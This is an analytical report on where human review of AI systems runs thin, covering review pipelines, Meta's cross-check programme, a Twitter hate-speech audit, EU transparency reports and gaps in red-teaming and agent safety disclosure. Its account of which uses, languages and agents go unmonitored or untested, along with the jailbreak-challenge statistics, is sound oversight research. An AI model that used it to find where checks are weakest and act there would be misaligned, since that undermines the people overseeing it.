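# Where human oversight attention runs thin in deployed AI systems

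## What does it mean for oversight attention to run thin?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having people check what AI systems do and step in when something goes wrong. Hospitals, banks, councils and technology companies rely on it as a safeguard, and lawmakers have begun to require it. *Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. The duty starts on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

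People can review only a small share of what a busy AI system produces. Someone decides which share, either by writing a rule or by leaving a default in place. Attention runs thin where a use of the system gets too little review, or review that is too poor, to catch the failures that matter in that use.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which named people monitor a system and intervene when they see a risk, and counts it as effective if harm becomes rarer or milder. Human review is the part of oversight in which a person examines an AI system's output, action or record and can act on what they find.

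Many writers use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably, but *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) separates them mainly by timing. Control prevents failures before or during operation, as a spending limit does. Oversight mostly happens afterwards, or through management and policy, and it finds failures, repairs them or gives people a reason to avoid the next one. The distinction is not sharp. In the paper's example, a factory inspector who rejects faulty goods can count as part of the production line or as an outside check on it. Human review can also be either, since someone who reads an answer before the customer does can prevent harm, but a week later they can only repair the damage or learn from it.

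### From an output to a correction

Suppose a pharmacy chain's chatbot tells a customer, in a fluent and polite answer, to take twice the safe dose of a painkiller. For the mistake to be corrected, the system must log the answer, an automated screen (a classifier or language model that scores activity) must flag it, and a triage rule, which ranks cases for a limited number of reviewers, must place it high enough in the queue. A person must then recognise the mistake, and somebody must act on it. A failure at any of these steps can leave the mistake uncorrected.

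Nobody can review an AI system's answer if it was never logged. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on the views of specialists at three workshops held in 2025 by NIST, the US standards agency, and on a review of 87 papers. Workshop participants said logging is difficult when the parts of a system run on many separate machines. They also mentioned staff who ask AI services work questions on personal devices, where their employer can't see them.

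Microsoft's published description of abuse monitoring on Azure OpenAI, a cloud service that businesses use to build products on OpenAI's models, shows how the later stages work in a real pipeline. Classifiers score prompts and outputs against set categories of harmful content. Other software scores each customer's pattern of use, giving more weight to harmful content that is frequent, severe or apparently deliberate. This is a sensible way to catch customers who misuse the service. But if the pharmacy's chatbot ran on Azure, its answer would probably pass the screen, because a single courteous answer with a wrong number in it meets none of these criteria.

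Microsoft says flagged material "might be sampled" for review, so a flag does not guarantee one. The default reviewer is another AI model. People review the material only "in some cases", when the automated review falls short of a confidence threshold or is unavailable. Customers with highly sensitive data can apply for an arrangement with no human review, and a pharmacy might well have good privacy reasons to do so. Microsoft warns that detection may then be less accurate.

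Even if the answer reaches a person, they can still miss it. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection problem, in which the relevant information has to be available and the reviewer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. A reviewer may be unable to see which tablets the customer bought, or may read the dose but, without training in medicines, not realize that it matters.

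Acting on a problem has its own conditions, which Gaube and colleagues group under capability (authority, skill and willingness) and feasibility. Some NIST workshop participants were unsure what their plan was after a monitor found an anomaly. When Microsoft confirms abuse on Azure, it emails the business customer and may suspend the customer's access if the abuse is severe or continues. The person at home with the painkillers learns of the mistake only if the business passes the message on.

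Losses compound along such a chain. If, for illustration, each of the five stages kept 80% of the bad outputs that reached it, only about a third of all bad outputs would end in a correction (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

### Coverage, depth and delay

Coverage is the share of a system's activity that any reviewer or automated screen examines. Review depth is the time, expertise and authority that a reviewer brings to one case. Delay is the time between an output and its review.

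These measures can give very different results. In a hypothetical example, an insurer's AI system writes 10,000 letters a day to claimants, and the insurer can pay for 1,000 minutes of reading a day. Here are some ways the insurer could use that time.

| Arrangement | Coverage | Depth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks glance at every letter | 100% by people | 6 seconds, no legal training | None: they read before posting |
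| Specialists study 20 letters | 0.2% by people | 50 minutes, full claim file | One month |
| Software scores every letter and staff read the worst 200 | 100% by software, 2% by people | 5 minutes, some training | One day |

With the clerks in place, the insurer could truthfully tell a regulator that a person checks every letter. In six seconds, a clerk can notice a missing name but is unlikely to notice that the system has misapplied an exclusion clause. The specialists would find that error, but only a month after the claimant had given up. With the scoring software, no person reads a letter that scores as safe, yet the insurer may still report full coverage. A coverage figure means little unless it is clear whether people or machines checked the letters.

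Manheim and Homewood suggest a rough measure for cases where nothing better exists: coverage × detection × remediation. If the clerks notice 5% of the faulty letters and correct every one they notice, their product is 1 × 0.05 × 1, or 5%. If the specialists notice 90% of the faults in front of them and can still repair half of those, their product is 0.002 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.09%. The clerks score much higher, but the formula leaves out errors prevented by fixing the system itself. The specialists may discover that the system misreads the same clause in every letter about flood damage, and one change would then prevent thousands of errors. The formula also leaves out any difference in how much harm each error does.

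Thin attention can mean that review is absent, shallow, or too late. Review is often absent for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Manheim and Homewood note that the developer generally has no oversight of what other people do with these models. Shallow review is harder to see from outside because a person is present. Manheim and Homewood describe workers whose job is to approve a decision that the software has in effect already made, which gives an automated process "a veneer of human oversight". Late review does little damage if someone can undo the harm, as when a bank reverses a fraudulent payment, but it is useless if the harm is permanent and happens before a person could have understood the problem.

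Gaps in coverage, shallow review and delay need different remedies. More staff can fill a gap in coverage, but they do little for shallow review if the reviewers lack authority or information. They do nothing for an action that takes effect in milliseconds, which needs a limit set in advance. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents (systems that carry out tasks rather than only answer questions), recommends figures that would help a manager tell these faults apart. The age of the approval queue indicates delay. Dwell time, meaning how long a reviewer keeps a case open, is a crude measure of how thorough the review was, since a person can keep a case open for ten minutes without understanding it. A better test is to plant known errors among the real cases and count how many the reviewers catch.

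### Why nobody can read everything

If a hypothetical service produces one million outputs a day and each takes two minutes to review, reviewing them all takes about 33,300 hours a day. At six hours of concentrated work per shift, the service would need about 5,550 reviewers on duty every day. It would have to employ nearly 7,800 if each worked five days a week.

A million outputs is small for the largest services. OpenAI told the news site Axios in 2025 that ChatGPT handled more than 2.5 billion prompts a day, according to Madhyamam's *ChatGPT handles over 2.5 billion prompts daily*. Spending two minutes on each reply would take almost 14 million reviewers on duty. Spending ten seconds on each would still take more than a million and allow only a cursory review.

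Automated screens exist because of this arithmetic, but a screen's precision, the share of flagged cases that are truly bad, depends on the base rate, which is how common bad cases are in the whole stream. Suppose 100 of the service's million outputs are truly harmful. A screen with a recall of 90% catches 90 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless outputs, it adds almost 10,000 false alarms, and its precision is below 1%. Reading the whole queue at two minutes a case would take 56 reviewers. If the company employs ten, they get through 1,800 cases, and with no better way of choosing among the flags, they would find about 16 of the 100 harmful outputs.

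*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) draws the same lesson for AI agents that write software. When most actions are harmless, even a low false-alarm rate can give human reviewers more alerts than they can handle. Reviewing every action equally makes scrutiny look even, but each case gets less of it. The work proposes that automated monitors inspect every action and send only selected cases to people. This is a design argument, since the author had not measured reviewers' time or the number of defects they missed.

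When reviewers have more cases than they can handle, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends slowing the system down, pausing low-priority agents or hiring more people. Each of these costs money or slows the work. An organisation that does none of them is in effect choosing to have its reviewers read faster or leave cases unread.

### Salience, risk and the long tail

Salience is how noticeable a case is to the public, the press or senior staff, regardless of how much harm it could do. Risk is the probability of a failure multiplied by the harm it would cause. This is slightly stricter than the EU AI Act's definition, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page gives as the "combination" of probability and severity. An output that goes wrong once in 100 times and costs someone £1 has an expected loss of a penny. One that goes wrong once in 10,000 times and costs £50,000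 has an expected loss of £5, so it is 500 times as risky even though it fails far less often.

Taco Bell's automated drive-through is an example of high salience and low risk. The AI Incident Database's *Report 6654* reproduces a 2025 BBC article about a customer who ordered 18,000 cups of water from the system. Videos of its mistakes spread widely, and the chain began to rethink its use of the technology. By then the system was in more than 500 drive-throughs and had handled some two million orders, according to the United Nations University's *A Bold Leap into AI and a Quick Course Correction*. The order that made it famous was a joke, though an ordering system could conceivably hurt someone, for instance by dropping an allergy request.

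Ridicule can also be out of proportion to how often a system fails. After people mocked the AI-written summaries in Google's search results in May 2024, the company's *AI Overviews* post reported content-policy violations on fewer than one in seven million of the unique queries that showed a summary. That figure covers harmful or obscene material and doesn't measure how often summaries were wrong. At that rate, a billion such queries could still produce about 140 violations.

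*Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) reports that one of the transcription tools that write up social work meetings was in use in 85 UK local authorities in 2025. The Ada Lovelace Institute, where Parker works, interviewed 39 social workers in 17 authorities. One described a summary that recorded suicidal ideation although the client had "at no point" talked about it (Social Work Today). A false entry like that can influence decisions about a vulnerable person and may end up in court. The time social workers spent checking the output ranged from a few minutes to hours. The institute called current approaches to evaluation "limited and light-touch", according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*.

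The interviews were few, and they show that such errors happen but not how often. No one has a reliable rate. Parker also allows that the tools, used responsibly, may produce notes as good as those of an overstretched social worker. It is still fair to call the use high-risk, because one uncaught error could clearly do serious harm.

Transcription in social work is part of the long tail of uses, languages, user groups and smaller models that each draw little notice but together make up much of the activity. Imagine a company whose flagship assistant carries 40% of its traffic, while 600 minor tools carry 0.1% each. No minor tool would rank near the top by size, but together they carry 60% of the traffic. A use in the tail isn't necessarily dangerous. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a text-adventure game, where extra oversight may be unnecessary and giving it little attention is a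 reasonable way to save money.

### Does attention follow prominence?

The claim to be tested is that oversight attention follows prominence more than risk. Rao and colleagues quote a workshop participant who made a version of this claim, complaining that current monitoring centres on incidents, which are "so dependent on news coverage". This is a single anonymous remark about one kind of monitoring. Other participants pointed to the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are easy to get. This is a rival explanation, because reviewers may neglect a use that is hard to measure whether or not it is prominent. Cost, privacy rules and legal duties could also influence what gets reviewed, independently of news coverage.

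More prominent systems are also often riskier. A service with hundreds of millions of users can do a great deal of harm, so heavy review of famous systems does not prove that attention is misplaced. It is more useful to compare uses with similar risk but different fame, or similar fame but different risk.

The claim would be weaker if reviewers examined obscure but dangerous uses as widely and as thoroughly as famous uses with the same expected harm. It would also be weaker if review budgets didn't change after a scandal, or changed only when new evidence of harm came in. If random checks in neglected areas found few serious failures, the neglect would seem justified. A lack of reported incidents in those areas would not justify it, because a use that nobody examines will produce few reports whether it is safe or not.

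## On social media, does human review go where the harm is?

Social media companies use AI classifiers to find posts that break their rules, and they pay people to check some of the results. Both classifiers and people make false positives, where they remove a post that broke no rule, and false negatives, where they leave a harmful post up. More human review does not always reduce both kinds of mistake. At Meta, the extra review that protected prominent users from false positives also kept some of their harmful posts online for days.

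### Meta's list of protected accounts

In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published internal documents about cross-check, a programme that gave Meta's most influential users special treatment. Meta then asked its Oversight Board for advice. The board reviews the company's moderation decisions and makes non-binding recommendations. Its *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*, published in December 2022, explains how the programme worked and who benefited from it.

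When Meta briefed the board, it was making about 100 million attempts a day to enforce its rules on Facebook and Instagram. Even at 99% accuracy, it would make a million mistakes a day. Cross-check addresses only the false positives among those mistakes.

If a classifier or moderator decides that an ordinary user's post breaks the rules, Meta normally removes it or covers it with a warning screen. If the user is on a cross-check list, the post stays up, and people can keep sharing it, until staff review it again. A regional team that knows the language and local context reviews it first. If that team agrees that the post breaks the rules, it passes the case to the Early Response Team, which can make exceptions, such as for newsworthy posts. The Early Response Team has no regional expertise and relies on translations. It can consult policy, legal and communications staff, and it sends a few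 cases to the company's global leadership. Counting the original flag, a post can go through five reviews before Meta takes it down.

Any one of these reviewers can clear the post and end the process, but removal requires everyone who sees it to find a violation. If each reviewer wrongly cleared a harmful post 10% of the time, independently of the others, the post would have a 19% chance of staying up with two further reviews (1 − 0.9²) and a 34% chance with four (1 − 0.9⁴). Each added reviewer makes wrongful removals less likely but makes harmful posts more likely to stay up for good.

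The process was also slow. Meta told the board that reaching a final decision took more than five days on average. The average was about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 for posts from Afghanistan and Syria, and one item waited 222 days. Meta also said that content gets most of its views while it is new, so a harmful post would have done most of its damage before anyone took it down.

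Meta ranked the queue by the severity of the suspected violation, with hate speech ahead of spam, and said the posts with long waits were mostly minor cases. The ranking did not always work. According to press reports cited by the Oversight Board, the footballer Neymar posted a video containing intimate images of another person without consent, and it stayed up for more than a day and drew 56 million views on Facebook and Instagram. Meta blamed a backlog. It told the board that it would normally have disabled the account, but in this case it had only removed the content.

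Meta's explanation of cross-check emphasised journalists in conflict zones and community leaders who draw attention to violence, but the company had no systematic way of finding them. It did have a team that made sure eligible government officials were on the lists, and businesses could qualify by spending or generating enough money on Meta's apps. Meta also considered how senior an executive would have to deal with a mistake, and tagged an account "extremely high severity" if a wrongful removal was likely to reach the chief executive.

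That criterion largely measures salience. Revenue also mattered. Average revenue per person in the United States and Canada was about 12 times that in the Asia-Pacific region. The two countries had 9% of Facebook's monthly users but 20% of the listed accounts and 42% of the content that went through list-based review.

A larger audience increases the expected harm both of wrongly removing a post and of leaving up one that breaks the rules. If Meta wrongly silences a health ministry during an epidemic, millions of people lose information, which is a reasonable argument for taking extra care with famous accounts. But many of the flagged posts from listed accounts did break the rules. Reviewers cleared between 30% and 90% of them, depending on the period, so at the low end, 70% of the posts that Meta had left up pending review were violations.

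### The queue for everyone else

In 2021 Meta began to add a second route, open to any user. An algorithm called the cross-check ranker scores flagged posts on how sensitive the topic is, how severe the penalty would be, how likely the flag is to be wrong, how many people the post may reach and how sensitive the account is. Apart from the last factor, the score is close to a ranking by risk, because it combines the chance of a mistake with the harm it would probably do.

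High-scoring posts join a queue for the same regional teams, but those teams have to deal with the listed accounts first.

| | Listed accounts | Posts chosen by the ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Who can qualify | Accounts that Meta has put on a list | Any user |
| Extra human review | Guaranteed | Only if reviewers have time left |
| If nobody gets to the post | It stays up | Meta carries out the original decision after two to four days |
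| Access to reviewers who can apply contextual rules | Always, before any removal | Rarely |
| Share of flags that reviewers overturned | 30–90% | 70–80% |

An ordinary user whose post Meta had flagged by mistake could therefore lose it because nobody had time to look, even though most of the flags that reviewers checked in this queue were wrong. The Oversight Board concluded that Meta was very probably enforcing many mistaken decisions that its own algorithm had picked out. Reviewers presumably started with the highest scores, so the posts that timed out may have contained fewer mistakes than the ones they reviewed. But reviewers overturned so many decisions that it's hard to believe the rest were mostly correct.

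Only specialist teams may apply certain rules that depend on context. A moderator working at scale isn't allowed to decide, for instance, whether an ambiguous remark is a threat against the police. About 0.01% of the content that Meta had marked for enforcement reached such a team through cross-check, or roughly 10,000 items a day if each of the 100 million daily enforcement attempts concerned a separate item. Meta had repeatedly said that the same policies applied to everyone. The board called this misleading because so few posts reached someone who could apply all the policies.

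Meta also could not show that the extra reviews led to better decisions. It judged cross-check by its overturn rate, which counts every reversal as a success, whether or not the second reviewer was right. Meta gave the board no sign that it tracked the accuracy of the final decisions.

Most of the reviewers' cases did not come from the list, though. Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* reports several thousand cases a day in 2021, a large majority of them selected by the ranker. Most cases were therefore chosen partly on risk, while prominence and money guaranteed review and gave access to reviewers with more authority.

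### What Meta changed

Meta agreed to carry out 11 of the board's 32 recommendations fully and 15 in part. It declined five and said it would assess whether one was feasible. It promised to clear the backlog and, where possible, to separate accounts listed for human rights reasons from those listed for business reasons. It said it already removed some extremely severe content before the extra review was complete. It refused to mark listed accounts publicly, saying this would make them targets, and refused to publish how many views harmful posts received while review was pending.

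In its report on the second half of 2024, Meta said it had begun to expand cross-check to protect more users from mistaken enforcement, and had moved its regional staff to the final layer of review. These teams no longer had the capacity to look regularly for people who should be on the list. That could matter a great deal to a local reporter, though probably little to a film star, whom Meta will hear about anyway. Meta had set up a way for its human rights staff to nominate people, but it would not publish how many had joined the list as a result.

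Rijo (2026), in *Meta's cross-check list grew 59-fold to 799,000 US accounts by 2025*, reports that the list covered 13,500 US accounts in 2020. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he had not seen it and was unsure whether the company had adopted the board's recommendations. Meta counted about 660,000 users and entities in October 2021, but that count was not limited to the United States, so it is not directly comparable with the US figures.

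A longer list could be fairer if it now includes many people who are not famous. It could also mean longer waits, because every listed account is guaranteed review by the same pool of reviewers. Outsiders cannot tell which has happened without knowing what kinds of accounts are on the list.

### One day on Twitter

Cross-check deals only with posts that Meta has already flagged. To measure what a platform misses, researchers need a sample of everything people post, which platforms rarely allow. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) uses a copy of all 375 million public tweets from a 24-hour period in September 2022, when Twitter (now X) still gave researchers broad access. The copy captured each tweet about ten minutes after it was posted.

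The researchers chose eight languages and, as a further check, four countries where most tweets are in English: the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya. For each of these 12 groups, they drew 30,000 tweets at random and another 15,000 with odds proportional to early engagement, meaning the likes, replies, retweets and quotes a tweet had received by the time of collection. The total was 540,000 tweets.

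Three trained native speakers labelled each tweet using Twitter's policy, which defines hate speech as attacks on people for a protected characteristic such as race, religion or gender. Other abuse did not count. The annotators agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the line between hate speech and other tweets is unclear.

Hateful tweets were rare, averaging 0.29% of tweets across the eight languages. But there were still about 225,000 a day in total, including some 11,000 that threatened or called for violence.

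Five months later, 144 (20.4%) of the 706 hateful tweets in the random language samples were gone. Users may have deleted some of these themselves, and the data do not distinguish their deletions from Twitter's. Twitter had suspended the accounts behind 8.6% of the hateful tweets, so the share it took down probably lies between 8.6% and 20.4%.

Twitter suspended 8.4% of the users who had posted a hateful tweet in the sample and 8.2% of those who had not. In a model that accounted for other features of the tweet and its author, scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely. For hate speech, the difference was between 0.2 and 2.8 points, depending on the model. When Tonneau and colleagues also accounted for what else users had posted that day, the odds of suspension were about 1.7 times as high for users who posted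 hateful tweets as for those who posted neutral ones. For scams and adult content, they were 4.6 times as high.

About 20% of hateful tweets had come down, whether they were violent (12 of 60) or not (132 of 646). If moderators had put the worst cases first, a larger share of the violent tweets should have come down. With only 60 violent tweets, the study could have missed a moderate difference, and the researchers say only that they detected no prioritisation.

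Hateful tweets with more early engagement were no more likely to disappear from Twitter and, if anything, were slightly less likely to. This counts against a simple version of the claim that attention follows prominence, because moderators who focused mainly on what most people were seeing should have removed the most visible hate more often.

Removals don't show which tweets moderators reviewed. Moderators may have looked at popular tweets and decided to leave them up, much as Meta's cross-check gave prominent users extra review and more chances to keep a post. There is no direct evidence that Twitter did this. Likes in the first ten minutes also measure only a tweet's audience, while salience includes the attention of journalists and executives.

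The gap between scams and hate fits the streetlight effect better, since platforms may act most on what is easiest to find. Among users sampled for a neutral tweet, those who were suspended typically had accounts less than four months old and about 20 followers, and their other tweets were often scams. Software can recognise such accounts without understanding the tweets, but telling hatred from mere rudeness often takes a person who knows the language.

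The tweets are four years old, all from one day, and the researchers judged only their text. Twitter also changed hands in October 2022, partway through the five months. The researchers attribute most of the result to the earlier management, because its moderation team stayed for about a month and even blatant calls for violence did not come down promptly. Excluding accounts that the new owners reinstated did not change the findings. The researchers also cite two lower estimates of removal rates, 3.6% for English-language hate on Twitter in 2020, from an earlier study, and about 5% for hate on Facebook in 2021, from leaked documents. The audit is good evidence of how a large platform allocated its effort in 2022, but X may moderate differently now.

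### What more reviewers could have done

Low removal rates could mean that hate is too hard to find, or that too few people were looking for it. To separate these explanations, Tonneau and colleagues tested automated detection on the labelled tweets. They used widely available hate speech classifiers, a commercial scoring service called Perspective, and GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken. None was reliable enough to remove posts on its own. The tools missed much of the hate when the cutoff was strict and flagged many harmless tweets when it was loose. Many of these false alarms were crude but permitted insults, and others quoted hateful language to report or condemn it.

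The classifiers were much better at ranking. About half of all hateful tweets were among the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores. At the average rate, a million tweets would contain 2,900 hateful ones. A person reading the 32,000 tweets with the highest scores would find about 1,450 of them, or one in every 22 tweets read, compared with one in every 345 when reading at random.

The researchers then simulated a triage system in which software ranks every tweet and people read from the top. If each moderator reads 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day, and three people judge each tweet, the system can review about 267 tweets a day per moderator. The researchers took moderator numbers from a report that X filed in October 2023 and assumed that 31% of these moderators dealt with hate, in line with the share of manual decisions that X attributed to hate speech in 2024.

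With that staffing, the simulated system prevented 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets, averaged over the six languages for which X gave numbers. Preventing 80% in all eight languages would take about 21,700 moderators and cost 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue, or roughly $400 million a year. English alone would cost 1.3% of revenue, and German about $21 million. If one person judged each tweet and read 200 an hour, about 3,600 moderators could reach 80% in all eight languages for 1.3% of revenue. These costs include only wages.

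The plan is affordable because the top 11% of hateful tweets drew 80% of the early engagement, while two-thirds drew none. Having reviewers see 80% of all hateful tweets, regardless of reach, would cost 16.6% of revenue.

The ranking is efficient, but it multiplies a tweet's hatefulness score by the logarithm of one plus its early engagement, so a tweet that nobody has liked or answered scores zero, however vicious it is. A death threat that only its target reads would rank at the bottom. Counting exposure is a sensible way to limit how much hate the public sees, but it would protect individual victims poorly.

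The simulation probably also overstates how well the method would work in practice. It uses engagement in the first ten minutes both to rank the tweets and to measure how much harm the review prevents. Real moderators would have to predict later engagement, and would sometimes be wrong. The simulation also assumes that reviewers recognise every hateful tweet they read and act before anyone else sees it. But a platform has more information about its users than outside researchers do, and better models could improve the ranking.

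Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate persists because of how platforms allocate resources, not because of technical limits. This seems right for English and German but is less convincing for Arabic and Turkish, where the best classifiers ranked hate poorly and reviewers would have to read far more to find it. These two languages account for much of the total cost.

Moderation would also cost less than the maximum fines for failing to do it, according to the study. Those fines can reach 10% of global turnover under Britain's Online Safety Act, and the maximum was €50 million under the German law in force in 2022. But a company that cares only about money will compare the cost of moderation with the fine it expects to pay. The study cites German fines of €2 million for Facebook and about €5 million for Telegram, both for procedural failings. German was the only language in the study with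 a legal duty of removal behind it, yet hateful tweets in German came down no more often than those in other languages.

### Which languages have moderators?

In the simulation, with the staffing that X reported, reviewers would have seen about 25% of hateful tweets in German but only about 1% of those in Spanish. Spanish accounted for 6.7% of original tweets and German for 0.7%, but X had not staffed the languages in proportion. The best classifier performed better in Spanish than in German, so software quality doesn't explain the gap. Simulated review meaningfully reduced exposure to hateful tweets in German, English and French, while Spanish, Arabic and Portuguese remained almost unmoderated.

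Part of this gap may arise because X reported its staffing numbers under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to publish details of their moderation. A European filing might leave out people who moderate Spanish for Mexico or Portuguese for Brazil. But evidence from Meta also suggests uneven coverage across languages. Meta told the Oversight Board that non-native speakers reviewed some languages with the help of translation tools and software that highlights slurs.

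Newer EU figures have not settled the matter, even though platforms have had to use the European Commission's common reporting format since the second half of 2025. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms Under the Digital Services Act*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined the first such reports from the eight largest social media platforms and found problems in all of them.

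A moderator who speaks several languages can be counted under each one, so the figures don't show how much time each language gets. Meta listed every moderator as proficient in English, though only 4% work exclusively in it. X reported slightly more moderators proficient in English than it had in total. YouTube reported 6,024 moderators not tied to any language, without explaining what they do. YouTube may serve small languages well if these moderators can handle posts in languages such as Latvian or Maltese, but if they mostly judge images, speakers of small languages may be no better off there than on other platforms.

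The number of moderators would matter less if automated screens worked equally well in every language. The Commission therefore asks for accuracy, precision and recall (the share of bad posts that a screen catches) in each of the EU's 24 official languages. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. X covered seven, and Pinterest gave no figures by language. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country, which hides minority languages and makes it hard to tell how well screens work in a language that several countries share.

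The overall figures are easy to misread. Facebook reported an accuracy of 100% after rounding, but a recall of only 52%, meaning its screens caught about half of the posts that broke the rules. Both can be true when bad posts are rare. If one post in 10,000 breaks the rules, a screen that misses half of those and makes no other errors still classifies 99.995% of all posts correctly. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for users' posts and 99.96% for advertisements, but it probably measured the two in different ways, and Trujillo and colleagues question whether they are comparable.

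The X figures support the view that some widely spoken languages get far less review than their volume justifies. They do not show that fame is the reason, because revenue, legal pressure and the location of a company's offices would also favour some of the same languages.

### From people to software

Platforms have been replacing some human review with automation. Tonneau and colleagues cite an October 2024 Reuters report that TikTok was cutting hundreds of jobs as it moved towards AI moderation. They add that platforms often defend such cutbacks as protecting free expression, and give Meta's January 2025 announcement, *More speech and fewer mistakes*, as an example.

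It is hard to measure how far the change has gone. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms must also file a record of each moderation action, and these records often contradict their summary reports. Trujillo and colleagues found that Meta described extensive automated moderation in its summaries but marked no records as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its records as manual, although it acted almost as soon as the content appeared.

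TikTok's records and its summary report agree more closely. The company filed 169 million records for the second half of 2025, and software alone handled about 91% of them. TikTok reported 97.6% precision for its automated moderation. That is far better than the public classifiers managed on hateful tweets, but the figure covers every kind of violation, including many that are easier to recognise than hate. If the same precision applied to the fully automated actions, about 3.7 million of them would have been mistakes.

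## Which models and uses are tested before release, and which are not?

AI developers can look for faults before anyone uses a product, for example through red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. Developers can then correct a fault before it hurts anyone, and one correction can protect every later user. But testers only find faults in the situations they try.

### A grid with too many cells

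Red-teaming coverage depends on which combinations of model, language, tool, user group and type of harm testers try. One combination might be a company's cheapest model answering teenagers' questions about drug doses in Bengali, with access to a pharmacy's stock list.

Suppose a developer sells four models, which work in 30 languages, use ten tools, serve five user groups and could cause 15 types of harm. That makes 4 × 30 × 10 × 5 × 15 = 90,000 combinations to test. If 50 testers each cover two combinations a day, they need 900 working days, or almost four years. Adding one tool creates 9,000 more combinations, and replacing one model makes the results for 22,500 combinations out of date. The count also leaves out faults that appear only when a model uses two tools together.

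Even very large tests cover only part of such a grid. In spring 2025 Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran a public challenge with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Over about a month, participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to carry out 44 harmful behaviours, and about 62,000 attempts (3.4%) succeeded (Gray Swan, 2025). Spread evenly, that would be about 1,860 attempts for each pairing of a model with a behaviour. Dividing those attempts among 20 languages and five user groups would leave about 19 per cell. At a success rate of 3.4%, there is only about an even chance that at least one of 19 attempts would succeed.

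Testers' skill matters as well as their number. Of the 4,508 people who took part in a November 2026 challenge, only 1,179 got any model to fail, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Providers can also retire models before testers finish with them, as happened with Grok-3 and Grok-4 during the work on *TukaBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for African languages.

Not every cell needs its own test. A model that refuses to help with fraud in Swedish will probably refuse in Danish too. Developers need to know when a result in one cell is good evidence about another.

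### What developers publish

Developers often describe their safety tests in a system card, a document they release with a model or product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded what the developers of 30 AI agents had made public by 31 December 2025.

The researchers used AI search tools to find 95 candidates. To qualify, an agent had to act with some independence, be open to the public, handle general tasks and work without programming. It also had to meet at least one measure of importance, such as 10,000 online searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion. Seven researchers filled in 45 fields per agent, and a second person reviewed every entry. They disagreed on 37 of the 1,350 entries and settled these by discussion. They relied on public documents and demos and did not test the agents' safety themselves. The companies had four weeks to correct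 the entries, but only four gave substantive comments.

The developers of 25 of the 30 agents had disclosed no internal safety results. For 23 agents, the researchers found no information about testing by outsiders. Only four agents had a system card that covered the agent and not just its underlying model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that also build leading models. OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT Agent included false statements, fairness, hacking ability and help with weapons. Moonshot AI and Manus had each published information in only one of the eight safety fields.

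The gaps also varied with the type of agent. The index rates autonomy from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user only observes.

| Type of agent | Number in the index | Usual autonomy | Safety fields with no public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | Levels 1–3 | 44% |
| Browser agents | 5 | Levels 4–5 | 60% |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | Often levels 3–5 once running | 66% |

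Developers therefore published less about the kinds of agent that give users fewer chances to step in. This is some evidence that developers don't disclose more about riskier agents, but autonomy is only one part of risk. A business agent that can reach only a company's internal records may do less damage than a chat assistant with access to the whole web.

A field may also be blank even though someone ran a test, because companies may keep results private and the researchers read documents only in English and Mandarin. The index provides even less evidence about obscure products and specialised ones, such as legal agents, because it leaves them out. But all 30 agents in it met a criterion for importance, so prominence is not enough to make a developer publish its safety tests.

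### Products built on another company's model

Most of the agents in the index run on a GPT, Claude or Gemini model, including many from companies that don't build such models. These companies add their own instructions, data and tools, and each addition can create faults that tests of the base model could not have found. The pharmacy chatbot that recommended a double dose of painkiller might run on a model whose developer had carefully tested whether it would help with chemical weapons, but the pharmacy would learn very little from those tests about whether the chatbot reads its list of medicines correctly.

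Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, and no testing of it by outsiders, although Perplexity had published research on defending such agents against attack. Users cannot easily intervene while Comet is carrying out a task. In 2025 security researchers found several vulnerabilities in Comet, including one that could expose data from services the user had connected.

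HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents, runs only on OpenAI's models. HubSpot had an outside firm test Breeze's security but published neither the method nor the results. HubSpot cannot foresee every way its customers will use Breeze, and the customers cannot inspect the models. Each company in the chain could easily assume that another has done the testing. Staufer and colleagues warn that documents that cover only the base model may falsely reassure buyers and regulators.

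One advantage of relying on a few base models is that if testers find a fault in one and its developer fixes it, every product that uses the model benefits. This works best for general faults, such as a tendency to help with fraud, and doesn't correct mistakes in one shop's data.

### Testing outside English

On Twitter, moderation was thinnest in some widely spoken languages, and AI safety research has a similar imbalance. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 count in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were only in English. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) cites a 2025 review of nearly 300 publications by Yong and colleagues, which found that even non-English languages with plenty of text for training models got minimal attention.

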